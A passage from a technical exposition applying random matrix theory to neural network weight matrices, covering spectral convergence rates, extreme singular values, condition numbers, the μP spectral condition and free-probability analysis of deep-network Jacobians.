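The 2014 theorem also requires the aspect ratio to be within order 1/n of its limit. Bai and Silverstein (2004), in *CLT for linear spectral statistics of large-dimensional sample covariance matrices*, explain that such a condition matters because aspect ratios can approach their limit arbitrarily slowly, and the spectrum then converges just as slowly. They compare each matrix with the law for its own dimensions. This is easy for a weight matrix, since m and n are known. For a 1000 by 1024 layer, it means using the law at γ = 0.977 rather than the quarter circle.

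### Why eigenvalues are more regular than independent samples

The eigenvalues of a random matrix repel each other, and two singular values are enough to show it. Let W be a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), whose entries are independent Gaussians of equal variance. Define

R₁² = (a + d)² + (b − c)², R₂² = (a − d)² + (b + c)².

The larger of R₁ and R₂ is the sum of the two singular values, and the smaller is the gap between them. The gap is zero only if two independent Gaussian quantities, such as a − d and b + c, are both zero. The probability of a gap smaller than ε is therefore of order ε², whereas for two independent points on a line it is of order ε.

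In a large matrix this repulsion acts between all the eigenvalues and keeps them close to evenly spread relative to the limiting density, a regularity called rigidity. Bourgade, Lopatto and Zeitouni (2023), in *Optimal rigidity and maximum of the characteristic polynomial of Wigner matrices*, found its exact scale for symmetric matrices with independent entries. Away from the edges, the largest displacement of any eigenvalue from its predicted place is close to (√2/π) ln n times the local spacing, or about 3 spacings at n = 1024. Their bound for a single eigenvalue corresponds to a typical displacement of √(ln n)/π spacings, or 0.8 at the same n. Their proof does not cover WWᵀ, for which Götze and Tikhomirov's 2011 theorem gives the same 1/n scale with a larger power of the logarithm. If the constant carries over to WWᵀ, D is about 0.003 at width 1024, roughly a ninth of the value for independent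 samples.

Sums over eigenvalues are even steadier. For any smooth function f, the variance of the sum of f(λ) over all n eigenvalues of WWᵀ stays bounded as n grows, whereas it would grow in proportion to n if the eigenvalues were independent. Lytova and Pastur (2009), in *Central limit theorem for linear eigenvalue statistics of random matrices*, call this a rather unusual property.

One of their tools, the Poincaré inequality, gives a short explanation for Gaussian weights. The variance of a function of independent Gaussians is at most the sum, over the variables, of each one's variance times its mean squared derivative. Here the variables are the n² weights, each with variance 1/n. The derivatives of the sum of f(λ) with respect to the weights are the entries of the matrix 2f′(WWᵀ)W, and their squares add up to 4 Σ λ f′(λ)². So the variance is at most

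(1/n) · 4 Σ λ f′(λ)²,

four times the average of λ f′(λ)² over the n eigenvalues, which does not grow with n. Each weight has only a slight influence on the sum, and there are n² of them to average out.

Bai and Silverstein's central limit theorem gives the size and limiting distribution of the fluctuations. If f is analytic on an interval containing the spectrum and the weights have a finite fourth moment, the sum of f over the eigenvalues differs from its limiting prediction by an amount of order 1, so the average of f converges at rate 1/n. If the weights are also real and have the same fourth moment as a Gaussian, the difference converges to a normal distribution whose mean and variance have explicit formulas.

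The formula for the mean implies that, for Gaussian weights, the average spectrum has a quarter of an eigenvalue more than the limit at each edge of the bulk and half an eigenvalue less spread between the edges. The average number of eigenvalues below any threshold inside the bulk therefore differs from the limiting prediction by at most about a quarter.

Bai and Silverstein's example is the logarithm of the determinant of WWᵀ, which is the sum of ln λ. For a layer with 4096 inputs, 1024 outputs and variance 1/n, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives −140.2. The correction to the mean is −0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.76, so the geometric mean of the singular values is 0.934 in practically every draw. An older approximation, which holds the number of outputs fixed and lets only the inputs grow, gives a log determinant near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71. This is off by almost 200 of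 those standard deviations, even though the layer has four times as many inputs as outputs.

This requires f to be smooth. The logarithm is not smooth at zero, where the bulk of a square layer ends, and the variance of the log determinant for such a layer grows like 2 ln n. Counting the eigenvalues below a threshold means summing a step function, and Bai and Silverstein show that these counts have no limit on the same scale. The variance of the counts also grows like ln n, which is why a logarithm appears in the distance for a single draw.

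### The square Gaussian layer in numbers

For a square layer with Gaussian weights of variance 1/n, the mean eigenvalue of WWᵀ varies around 1 with standard deviation √2/n (section 1). The average of n independent draws from the Marchenko–Pastur law at γ = 1, which has variance 1, would have standard deviation 1/√n. At width 1024, these standard deviations are 0.0014 and 0.031.

The mean squared eigenvalue is also shifted, with an average over random matrices that is 1/n above its limit of 2, as in section 2. Its standard deviation is 6/n to leading order, by Bai and Silverstein's covariance formula. If the eigenvalues were independent draws from the limiting distribution, there would be no shift, and the standard deviation would be √(10/n).

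| Width | Mean eigenvalue: spread | Same, independent draws | Mean squared eigenvalue: shift | Spread | Same, independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0055 | 0.063 | 0.0039 | 0.023 | 0.20 |
| 1024 | 0.0014 | 0.031 | 0.0010 | 0.0059 | 0.099 |
| 4096 | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 0.0015 | 0.049 |

Even at width 256, the mean squared eigenvalue of a single random matrix is typically within about 1% of the limit. At every width, the average over many draws differs from the limit by a sixth of the spread between draws, so this difference can't be detected in a single matrix.

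### Other weight distributions

Uniform weights give the same limiting spectrum as Gaussian weights, but the mean eigenvalue fluctuates less. Its standard deviation is √(κ₄ − 1)/n, with κ₄ as in section 2. At width 1024 that is 0.0014 for Gaussian entries (κ₄ = 3) and 0.0009 for uniform ones (κ₄ = 1.8). For entries equal to ±a it is exactly 0, because every squared weight is the same.

Lytova and Pastur proved the general version, in which the variance of a sum over eigenvalues has an additional term proportional to κ₄ − 3, which is negative for uniform entries. Najim and Yao, in *Gaussian fluctuations for linear spectral statistics of large random covariance matrices*, found a similar term in the shift. This term makes the shift of the mean squared eigenvalue in section 2, (κ₄ − 2)/n, depend on the weight distribution.

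This correction becomes large in sparse layers. Suppose we keep each Gaussian weight with probability p, set the others to zero, and rescale to restore the variance. Then κ₄ = 3/p. With 1% of the weights kept, κ₄ is 300, and the mean squared eigenvalue at width 1024 averages 2.29 instead of 2. Götze and Tikhomirov (2007) proved a matching theorem, which gives a bound of order (np)^(−1/2) on the distance between the average distribution and the limit. The bound depends on np, the average number of connections per unit, which is only about 10 here.

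### What a single input sees

The fast rate holds for the spectrum as a whole, but how much the layer stretches a single input also depends on how that input lines up with the singular vectors. If x has length 1, the squared length of Wx is the sum of sᵢ²(vᵢ·x)², where vᵢ is the input direction belonging to the singular value sᵢ. The weights (vᵢ·x)² are random and vary much like independent samples. For a square Gaussian layer, the squared length has a standard deviation of √(2/n), as in section 1. At width 1024, this is about 32 times the standard deviation of the mean eigenvalue.

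Xi, Yang and Yin (2017), in *Convergence of eigenvector empirical spectral distribution of sample covariance matrices*, proved that this difference in rates applies to the whole distribution of eigenvalues when each is weighted by the squared overlap of its eigenvector with a fixed direction. For aspect ratios away from 1, this weighted distribution converges at about n^(−1/2) in a single draw and at about 1/n when averaged over draws. So a layer's spectrum can match the Marchenko–Pastur law to three decimal places while the gain on a particular input is several per cent off.

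### Measuring convergence in practice

One can check an initialiser by drawing several matrices at each of a few widths, say 128, 256, 512, 1024 and 2048, using the code that initialises the actual network and keeping the aspect ratio constant. For each matrix, one computes the singular values and a few summary numbers, such as the mean squared eigenvalue and D. The shift (the average over draws minus the value under the limiting law) and the spread (the standard deviation between draws) need separate treatment.

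The standard error of the shift is the spread divided by the square root of the number of draws. For the mean squared eigenvalue of Gaussian matrices, the spread is 6/n and the shift is 1/n, so at any width it takes 144 draws to bring the standard error down to half the shift. Dividing each matrix by the root mean square of its entries lowers the spread to 2/n and the number of draws to 16, because it removes fluctuations in overall scale, which account for most of the variance between draws. The rescaling also removes the leading dependence of the spread on the weight distribution, though not that of the shift. But it would hide an error in the variance of the weights, so the mean eigenvalue needs a separate check.

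The next step is to plot the logarithm of each quantity against the logarithm of the width and fit a straight line. For smooth averages over the spectrum, the slopes for the shift and the spread should both be close to −1. Sixteen draws at each of the five widths determine the slope of the spread to about ±0.08, which is enough to distinguish −1 from the −1/2 that independent samples would give. For D the fitted slope is a little shallower, around −0.8 over these widths, because of the factor ln n. A shift that levels off at a non-zero value suggests that the matrix does not match the assumed law. For example, cutting a normal distribution at two standard deviations without correcting for the lost variance makes the mean eigenvalue 23% too low at every width.

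The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common shortcut, is far too lenient here because its thresholds for D assume independent samples. At the 5% level, it rejects a matrix only if D is above 1.36/√n, or 0.042 at n = 1024, whereas a correct random matrix has a D of about 0.003. A matrix with a weight variance 10% too high would have a D of only about 0.03 and would pass, although its mean eigenvalue would be about 70 standard deviations from the correct value. It is better to compare D with its distribution in a few hundred matrices of the same shape, drawn from a known-good generator.

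Fitting the Marchenko–Pastur law to an untrained layer would hide the 10% error in the variance completely, because the variance would be one of the fitted parameters. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, note that the law describes an untrained layer without any free parameters. For trained layers, where no such prediction exists, they set the lower edge to the smallest observed singular value and fit the upper edge and the variance.

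The shape of a histogram depends on its bins. In a square layer the density of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ is infinite at zero. With 50 equal bins between 0 and 4, the first bin contains 18% of the eigenvalues, and the height of its bar depends mostly on the bin width. The singular values have a bounded density, so they are easier to plot. Smoothing a histogram also spreads some of its mass past the edges of the bulk, where it can look like outliers. The cumulative share F(x) needs neither bins nor smoothing.

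### Unfolding and level spacing

The tests so far compare a spectrum with a known limiting shape. Other tests use the spacing between neighbouring singular values, which has the same statistics for a wide class of random matrices, whatever their limiting distribution. These tests come from nuclear physics, where the overall density of energy levels varies from nucleus to nucleus. They are also useful when the limiting shape is unknown, as it is after training.

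The first step is unfolding, which removes the overall density. Let N(s) be a smooth curve for the expected number of singular values below s. Replacing each singular value sᵢ with ξᵢ = N(sᵢ) gives values with an average spacing of 1 everywhere. For a square layer at initialisation, N(s) is nG(s), with G taken from the Marchenko–Pastur law. Thamm and colleagues instead estimate N(s) from the data by replacing each singular value with a Gaussian bump, whose width depends on the distance to its fifteenth neighbour on either side, and adding up the bumps.

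The second step is to sort the unfolded values and take the gaps s between neighbours. For a large real random matrix, their distribution is very close to the Wigner surmise,

P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

The 2 by 2 example above follows this formula exactly. R₁ and R₂ are independent, and each is the length of a vector with two independent Gaussian components, so each has a density of the form s·exp(−cs²). The smaller of the two has a density of the same form, and rescaling its mean to 1 gives the surmise.

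If the singular values were independent, their gaps would have density exp(−s), which is largest at zero. Among the 1023 gaps of a layer of width 1024, about 8 would be smaller than a tenth of the average gap under the Wigner surmise, and about 97 if the values were independent. The Brody distribution interpolates between these cases with a parameter β, which is 0 for independent values and 1 for the surmise. In Thamm and colleagues' fits, the uncertainty of β was about 0.1 for layers with 512 singular values and 0.04 for the largest layers.

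Matrices whose singular values have the same limiting distribution can still differ in how those values are spaced. The symmetric random matrix in section 2 also has quarter-circular singular values, but they are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so positive and negative eigenvalues from distant parts of the spectrum end up side by side. These hardly repel each other, and about 50 of the 1023 gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average, instead of 8.

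Unfolding also discards information. Multiplying every weight by 1.05 leaves every gap unchanged if N(s) is estimated from the data, and a single outlier affects only one gap out of a thousand. Orthogonal matrices can't be unfolded, since their singular values are all equal and have no density to remove.

### Number variance

Level spacing compares only neighbours. The number variance tests for regularity over longer distances. Place an interval of length ℓ at random positions along the unfolded spectrum and count the values inside. The average count is ℓ, and the number variance Σ²(ℓ) is the variance of the count. For independent values it equals ℓ. For real random matrices it is approximately

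Σ²(ℓ) = (2/π²) [ln(2πℓ) + 0.577 + 1 − π²/8].

For an interval expected to contain ℓ singular values, the variance of the count is 0.9 at ℓ = 10 and 1.4 at ℓ = 100, compared with 10 and 100 if the values were independent. In a histogram with 50 bins between 0 and 2, a bin in the middle of the spectrum of a layer of width 1024 contains about 23 singular values. That count varies by about 1 from draw to draw, so the usual error bar of √23, or 4.8, is almost five times too wide.

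The number variance depends strongly on the choice of N(s). If N(s) comes from smoothing the data, it follows some of the spectrum's own fluctuations and removes them from the count. Thamm and colleagues found that the result depends on the smoothing window, and they don't plot it for intervals much longer than the window. Logarithmic growth is still easy to distinguish from linear growth over the range they do plot. At initialisation this restriction is unnecessary, because the Marchenko–Pastur law gives N(s) without smoothing.

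## The largest and smallest singular values

Weak convergence of the spectrum does not determine the limits of individual singular values, so the largest and smallest require separate theorems. In an n × n Gaussian layer with weight variance 1/n, the largest singular value converges to 2, the upper edge of the limiting distribution. The smallest shrinks like 1/n, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest grows without bound as n increases.

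### When the largest value stays at the edge

The largest singular value of W, also called its operator norm ‖W‖, is the most by which W can stretch any input. Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, give Bai and Yin's theorem about its limit. If the entries are independent copies of one variable with mean zero and a finite fourth moment, then with probability 1

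‖W‖ → σ_w(1 + √γ)

as the layer grows with γ fixed, and the smallest singular value tends to the lower edge, σ_w|1 − √γ|. If the fourth moment is infinite, ‖W‖ is unbounded as the layer grows, even when the variance is finite and the bulk converges as usual.

A single large entry can push the largest singular value, ‖W‖, past the edge at 2. W maps the j-th coordinate vector to its j-th column, so ‖W‖ is at least the length of every column and therefore at least the absolute value of every entry. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. If we scale it to variance 1/n, the largest entry of a square layer is typically about 2.7 in absolute value at width 1024 and 3.8 at width 8192. Both exceed 2, even though the histogram of singular values still approaches the quarter circle. The standard initialisers avoid this problem because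 normal, uniform and truncated normal weights have finite moments of every order.

Let σ = σ_w/√n be the standard deviation of one entry. For Gaussian weights, Gordon proved that the average of ‖W‖ is at most σ(√m + √n) at every size. Adding a matrix E to W changes ‖W‖ by at most the Frobenius norm of E (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For independent Gaussian entries, this fact and Gordon's bound imply that ‖W‖ exceeds σ(√m + √n + t) with probability at most 2exp(−t²/2). For a square matrix of width 1024 with σ_w = 1, setting t = 4 shows that ‖W‖ exceeds 2.125 with probability at most 7 in 10,000.

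### The Tracy–Widom law

The fluctuations are much smaller than this bound. Near the upper edge, the Marchenko–Pastur density vanishes like the square root of the distance to the edge, so the share of eigenvalues of WWᵀ within a distance δ of it is of order δ^(3/2). Each eigenvalue is 1/n of the total, so the largest should lie within about n^(−2/3) of the edge.

Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, gives this heuristic and proves the full law for Gaussian matrices. For an m by n matrix of standard normal entries with n ≥ m (otherwise m and n change places), define a centre and a scale,

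μ = (√(n−1) + √m)²,

τ = (√(n−1) + √m) · (1/√(n−1) + 1/√m)^(1/3).

As the matrix grows, its largest squared singular value, minus μ and divided by τ, converges to the Tracy–Widom distribution. For a weight matrix, both μ and τ are multiplied by σ². The limiting distribution function is

F₁(s) = exp(−½ ∫ₛ^∞ [q(x) + (x − s) q(x)²] dx),

where q solves q″ = xq + 2q³ and decays like the Airy function for large x. It has mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27. For a square layer with variance 1/n, the scale σ²τ is close to 2.52 n^(−2/3).

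| Width | Average largest singular value | Standard deviation | Exceeded in 1 draw out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.943 | 0.051 | 2.070 |
| 1024 | 1.992 | 0.0079 | 2.012 |
| 8192 | 1.998 | 0.0020 | 2.003 |

These values follow from Johnstone's formulas. Making the layer eight times as wide divides both the standard deviation and the distance from 2 by about four. Fluctuations in the mean eigenvalue, which averages over the whole spectrum, shrink faster, in proportion to 1/n.

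The formulas are reliable well below these widths. Johnstone drew 10,000 matrices at each of several sizes and counted how often the largest eigenvalue fell below given percentiles of the limit. For 100 by 100 matrices, 50.0% fell below the median, 95.0% below the 95th percentile and 99.1% below the 99th. Even for 5 by 5 matrices, the upper two figures were 94.8% and 98.8%, although the lower tail was well off. *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* (El Karoui, 2003) showed that the same centre and scale work when one dimension is far larger than the other, as in a narrow model's embedding table. The limit is also the same for other independent, identically distributed entries whose tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's, such as uniform and truncated normal weights.

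The last column of the table is useful for judging outliers. The edge itself is too low a threshold. About 80% of the Tracy–Widom distribution lies below the centre μ, which is almost exactly at the edge, so a little under a fifth of untrained layers have a singular value above 2. At width 1024, a value of 2.01 is unremarkable, while 2.05 is strong evidence against a purely random matrix with this variance.

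Johnstone used the law in this way on speech data, with 162 recordings of one sound measured at 256 frequencies. Three eigenvalues of the covariance matrix clearly stood apart from the rest. The fourth was 3447, while noise alone would exceed 1768 only one time in a hundred. The same argument extended down to the twelfth, although a plot of the spectrum had shown only a slight upturn there. The test needs care with trained weights, because the variance of the random part is no longer known and learning can push values out of the bulk.

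### The smallest singular value

The upper edge is "soft", since singular values can fall slightly past it. In a square layer the lower edge is zero, which no singular value can cross, and random matrix theorists call this a hard edge. The heuristic used for the upper edge also estimates the smallest singular value. The quarter-circle density at zero is 2/π when σ_w = 1, so the share of singular values below a small δ is about 2δ/π. Setting this share equal to 1/n gives a smallest singular value of order 1/n.

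A geometric argument in Rudelson and Vershynin explains the same scale. Each column of W has length close to 1. The other n − 1 columns span all but one direction of the output space, so the column's distance from their span is the size of its component along the remaining direction, which is about 1/√n. A typical unit vector x that W nearly sends to zero has coefficients of about 1/√n on all n columns. Multiplying this coefficient size by the distance gives a length of about 1/n for Wx.

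Alan Edelman computed the exact law for Gaussian entries in 1988. Forrester, Rahman and Shen (2026), in *The random matrix hard edge*, identify this as apparently the first use of hard-edge scaling in the literature. In our scaling, with σ_w = 1,

P(smallest singular value ≤ t/n) → 1 − exp(−t − t²/2).

The median smallest singular value is 0.545/n, which is 0.0085 at width 64, 0.00053 at width 1024 and 0.000067 at width 8192. Unlike the largest singular value, the smallest does not become more predictable relative to its typical size as width grows. For small t, the probability that it falls below t/n is close to t, so one draw in ten has a smallest singular value below about 0.1/n, however wide the layer.

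Edelman's proof used an explicit formula for the joint density of the eigenvalues, which exists only for Gaussian entries. Tao and colleagues proved in 2009 that the law holds for any entries with mean zero, equal variance and enough finite moments. They treated the smallest singular value of W as the reciprocal of the largest singular value of W⁻¹, which they estimated from a small random sample of the rows of W⁻¹. This reduces the problem to projections of the columns of W onto a low-dimensional space. Each coordinate of a projection is a weighted sum of many independent entries, so it is close to Gaussian. In their simulation of 150,000 matrices of size 100, the curves for Gaussian and ±1 entries were indistinguishable.

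### The condition number

The condition number κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It bounds how errors grow when one solves Wx = h for x: a relative error ε in the matrix causes a relative error of at most κε in the solution. For a wide square Gaussian layer κ is close to 2n/t, with t distributed as above. Its median is about 3.7n, or 230 at width 64, 3,700 at width 1024 and 30,000 at width 8192. Finch (2015), in *Condition Numbers of Matrices*, gives Edelman's result for the average logarithm,

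E[ln κ] = ln n + 1.537 + o(1),

so the geometric mean of κ is about 4.65n. The last term vanishes as n grows.

The ordinary mean of κ is infinite because the probability that κ exceeds xn, about 2/x for large x, falls too slowly as x grows. At any large width, about one layer in fifty has a condition number above 100n. Edelman and Rao (2005), in *Random matrix theory*, compare these results with the rules of thumb that John von Neumann and his colleagues used in the 1940s, when they chose random matrices to test methods for solving linear equations. Von Neumann gave the expected condition number as about n. He and Herman Goldstine put the probability of κ < 10n at about 1, but it is about 0.80. The probability of κ < n is only about 0.02.

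As a square Gaussian layer gets wider, its spectrum becomes more predictable but the layer becomes harder to invert. The extreme condition number κ comes from a single direction out of n. The ratio of the 99th to the 1st percentile of the singular values tends to about 120, and a random input has on average only 1/n of its squared length along the worst direction. The smallest singular value is therefore harmless in an ordinary forward pass, but it matters when recovering a layer's input from its output. At width 8192, this recovery can lose four or five of the roughly seven significant digits that 32-bit arithmetic carries. A square orthogonal layer has a condition number of 1 at any width.

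A rectangular shape removes the growth. With γ fixed and different from 1, both ends of the spectrum converge to non-zero edges, and

κ → (1 + √γ) / |1 − √γ|.

κ is 3 for a layer with four times as many inputs as outputs, or the reverse, and 2 for the 3 by 3 convolution in section 2. At γ = 0.9, κ rises to about 38. For the layer with 4096 inputs and 1024 outputs, the smallest singular value is about 0.502 with a standard deviation of 0.0025, since fluctuations at this lower edge also follow the Tracy–Widom law. For this layer, κ describes only the 1024 input directions that W does not send to zero.

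A fixed difference between the dimensions does not keep the condition number bounded as the width grows. Rudelson and Vershynin show that the smallest singular value of an N by n random matrix with unit-variance entries is of order √N − √(n−1) for any N ≥ n. Adding ten outputs to a square layer therefore raises its smallest singular value roughly tenfold, but the condition number still grows in proportion to the width.

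### The operator norm and the size of an update

The formula ‖W‖ ≈ σ(√m + √n) also leads to a rule for choosing σ that accounts for how a network changes during training, unlike the variance argument in section 1. The learning rate is the factor that multiplies the gradient to give each weight update. If every layer keeps the same learning rate as the network widens, the updates can become too large in some layers or too small to matter.

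The maximal update parametrisation (μP) is a rule for scaling initial variances and learning rates with width so that the network learns features at the same rate at every width. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced it in 2021 with a technical theory of infinitely wide networks. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, derived it from a condition on operator norms. They call the hidden activations for an input its features, and ask for two things in every hidden layer: the features should have entries of order 1, and one training step should change them by an amount of order 1. Their condition is

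‖W‖ = Θ(√(m/n)) and ‖ΔW‖ = Θ(√(m/n)),

where ΔW is the update and Θ means equality up to constant factors that do not depend on width. The ratio comes from lengths. An input with n entries of order 1 has length about √n, an output with m such entries has length about √m, and the layer has to turn one into the other.

The operator norm is an upper bound on stretching, so the condition works only if actual inputs come close to that bound. They do for an update. With a single training example, ΔW = −η g xᵀ, where η is the learning rate, x is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the error with respect to the sums h. This matrix has one non-zero singular value, and its input direction is x, so ΔW stretches x by exactly ‖ΔW‖. The initial Gaussian weights stretch a typical input by σ√m, and the maximum is σ(√m + √n), so a typical input is stretched by at least half the maximum if the layer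 has at least as many outputs as inputs.

This alignment allows tiny changes in the weights to have a large effect. In a square layer, initial weights with an operator norm of order 1 have entries of order 1/√n, while a single-example update with the same norm has entries of order 1/n. At width 1024 the typical weight changes by roughly a thirtieth of its size, yet the layer's output changes by an amount comparable to the output itself. Some optimisers keep the Frobenius norm of the update proportional to that of the weights, which would make the operator norm of a low-rank update grow like √n.

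### What the condition implies for the initial variance

Setting σ(√m + √n) equal to a constant c times √(m/n) gives

σ = c √(m/n) / (√m + √n).

The denominator is of the same order as the larger of √m and √n. If m ≥ n, σ is of order 1/√n and the variance is of order 1/n. If m < n, σ is of order √m/n and the variance is of order m/n². In one formula, σ = Θ((1/√n) · min{1, √(m/n)}).

The learning rate for plain gradient descent follows in the same way. For a step to change the loss by an amount of order 1, the product of ‖ΔW‖ and the gradient norm must be of order 1, so the gradient norm is of order √(n/m). Since ΔW is η times the gradient, η must be of order m/n. The table shows how the two rules scale with the network's width d when the data and output sizes are fixed.

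| Layer | Spectral condition: σ | He rule: σ | Spectral condition: learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (fixed size to d) | constant | constant | d |
| Hidden (d to d) | 1/√d | 1/√d | constant |
| Output (d to fixed size) | 1/d | 1/√d | 1/d |

The He rule, with variance 2/n, satisfies the initial condition in every layer that widens or keeps its shape, but not in the output layer. For a classifier with ten outputs and 1024 hidden units, and with the constant √2 in both rules, the He rule gives the output matrix a σ of 0.044 and an operator norm of about 1.55, while the condition requires 0.0044 and 0.15. The He values are 10 times larger at this width and 29 times larger at width 8192.

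Before training, a random output matrix sends most of a typical feature vector to zero, and under the He rule the outputs are of order 1, as the variance argument predicts. But training tends to turn the features towards the top singular directions of the output matrix, where the stretch is √(n/m) times larger than the condition allows, and the outputs can then blow up in wide networks. The variance argument does not cover this case because it assumes that the input is independent of the weights.

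The condition determines how σ scales but not its constant factor. In a square hidden layer, σ_w² = 2 and the Arcee Trinity recipe's σ_w² = 0.25 both satisfy it, as does an orthogonal matrix with gain 1. The fixed standard deviation of 0.02 from GPT-2 violates it because the upper edge then grows with width (section 2). Embedding tables differ because their input is a one-hot vector, which has Euclidean length 1 instead of √n, so the condition requires the table's norm to be of order √m. With a fixed vocabulary, this means entries of constant size at every width.

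The derivation starts from a linear network trained for one step on one example. Its extension to real training assumes that updates do not cancel what is already there, that the activation function preserves the scale of the signal, and that the batch size does not grow with width. Yang and colleagues checked the alignment numerically in ReLU and tanh networks with hidden layers of 300 units. They measured the stable rank of the updates, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared operator norm and roughly counts the directions that matter. It stayed below 10, of a possible 300, even for large batches.

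### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The assumption about batches is less secure for language models, since one batch can hold millions of tokens. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers (the architecture of current language models) at widths from 128 to 4096. They used optimisers that transform the gradient as a whole matrix, including Muon, which makes all the gradient's singular values nearly equal. Learning rates chosen at width 128 transferred better to wider models under μP than under the standard practice of keeping them constant, but for several optimisers the best learning rate still increased with width.

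Qiu and colleagues traced the drift to the stable rank. These optimisers fix the typical entry size of an update, and μP converts entry size into operator norm by assuming that the stable rank stays bounded. Late in training, the stable rank grew with width instead. For a given entry size, the operator norm is inversely proportional to the square root of the stable rank, so the updates' operator norms were too small to meet the condition. Normalising each update to an operator norm of exactly √(m/n) restored the transfer. For the initial weights, setting the operator norm through the entry size is safe, because by the table above σ(√m + √n) is within 3% of the average operator norm at width 64 and within 0.5% at width 1024.

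In runs with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Muon and two similar optimisers needed about 1.4 times less computation than the widely used AdamW to reach the same loss when their learning rates followed μP and the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) scaled as one over the width. Without this scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared as models grew. These experiments give little evidence about the initial variance, because Qiu and colleagues started the output layer at zero under both rules, which removed the only initial difference between them. They warn that μP may need a further correction over width ranges of more than tenfold when the amount of training data grows with the model.

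*Extending μP* (2026) derived the learning-rate scaling for several optimisers from the spectral condition. It found that Muon needs no adjustment for width, since the current version already multiplies an update of operator norm 1 by √(m/n). *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) addresses how to keep the condition true throughout training, not only in the first steps.

Depth is now a more active research subject than width. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) describes transfer across widths as well understood for optimisers such as plain gradient descent and Adam. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to residual networks with L blocks. If each block multiplies two or more weight matrices, the block's multiplier times the product of the matrices'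 norms, each divided by √(m/n), must be of order 1/L. With only one matrix per block, a multiplier of order 1/√L is enough. In the paper's tests on GPT-2-style models, the 1/L rule gave stable feature updates and transferable learning rates, while the standard parametrisation and the 1/√L rule often failed.

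## The spectrum of a deep network when width is infinite

A deep network multiplies many random matrices, and the product has a far wider spectrum than any of its factors. The product of a hundred square Gaussian layers with variance 1/n still has a mean squared singular value of 1, but half of its singular values lie below about 10⁻¹⁵. These figures hold in the limit where the depth L stays fixed and the width n goes to infinity. They need corrections when depth is comparable to width.

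### The Jacobian as a product

Take a plain network of L square layers. Layer l computes the sums h_l = W_l x_{l−1} + b_l and passes on x_l = φ(h_l), where φ is the activation function. A small change in x_{l−1} changes the sums by W_l times that change, and each output then changes by the slope φ′ at its own sum. Chaining the layers together gives the input–output Jacobian

J = D_L W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D_1 W_1,

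where D_l is the diagonal matrix of the slopes in layer l. For ReLU the slopes are 1 where the sum is positive and 0 elsewhere.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients, multiplies the error at the output by Jᵀ to carry it back to the input, and by part of the same product to carry it to a layer in between. If J has a singular value of 10⁻⁶, an error along the corresponding singular direction reaches the input a million times smaller. Saxe and colleagues therefore asked for all the singular values of J to be close to 1, a condition they called dynamical isometry. Linear networks with orthogonal weights satisfy it exactly. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli worked out the whole spectrum of J for networks with activation functions in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017).

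### Multiplying large random matrices

The singular values of two matrices do not determine those of their product. Suppose each of two matrices doubles lengths along one axis and halves them along a perpendicular one. If both double the same axis, the product has singular values 4 and ¼. If the second doubles the axis that the first halves, both singular values are 1. Large random matrices are easier to handle because the directions of one have no particular relation to those of the next. Dan Voiculescu's theory of free probability makes this lack of relation precise. Two large matrices are free if the moments of any product of them depend only on the moments of each one, according to fixed rules. Freeness is the counterpart of independence for matrices, whose order of multiplication matters.

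The rule for second moments already explains most of what happens in a deep network. Let A and B be free, with positive eigenvalues whose average is 1 in each matrix. Then the average squared eigenvalue of AB is

(average squared eigenvalue of A) + (average squared eigenvalue of B) − 1,

so the variance of the eigenvalues of AB is the sum of the two variances. If A and B had the same eigenvectors and randomly paired eigenvalues, the second moments would multiply instead. For ten factors of variance 1, the variance is 10 if the factors are free and 1023 if they share their eigenvectors.

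The whole distribution needs a function of the moments m_k, the S-transform. Let M(z) = m₁/z + m₂/z² + …, and let M⁻¹ be its inverse function. Then

S(u) = (1 + u) / (u M⁻¹(u)),

and the S-transform of a product of free matrices is the product of their S-transforms. The eigenvalues of JJᵀ are the same as those of a product of the matrices W_lᵀW_l and D_l², because the trace of a product does not change when its factors move round in a circle. One therefore computes S for each factor, multiplies, and solves for M(z). The function (1 + M(z))/z is the Stieltjes transform of section 2 up to its sign, and its imaginary part gives the density.

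This argument has a gap, because the standard theorems on freeness assume independent factors, but the slopes in D_l depend on W_l and on every earlier weight matrix. Pastur (2020), in *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, closed the gap for Gaussian weights. He replaced each D_l with a matrix whose slopes have the same distribution but do not depend on the weights, and showed that the limiting spectrum is the same. The formula then holds with probability 1 for a single draw of the network. The theorem requires the activation function and its slope to be bounded, so it covers tanh but not ReLU. *Almost Sure Asymptotic Freeness of Neural Network Jacobian with Orthogonal Weights* (2019) and *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron* (2021) give proofs for random orthogonal weights.

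### Gaussian layers without an activation function

In a linear network every slope is 1, so J is just the product of the weight matrices. With Gaussian weights of variance 1/n, the moments of one factor are the Catalan numbers of section 2. They give M⁻¹(u) = (1 + u)²/u and hence S(u) = 1/(1 + u). For L layers S is (1 + u)^(−L), and turning this back into M⁻¹ gives

M⁻¹(u) = (1 + u)^(L+1) / u.

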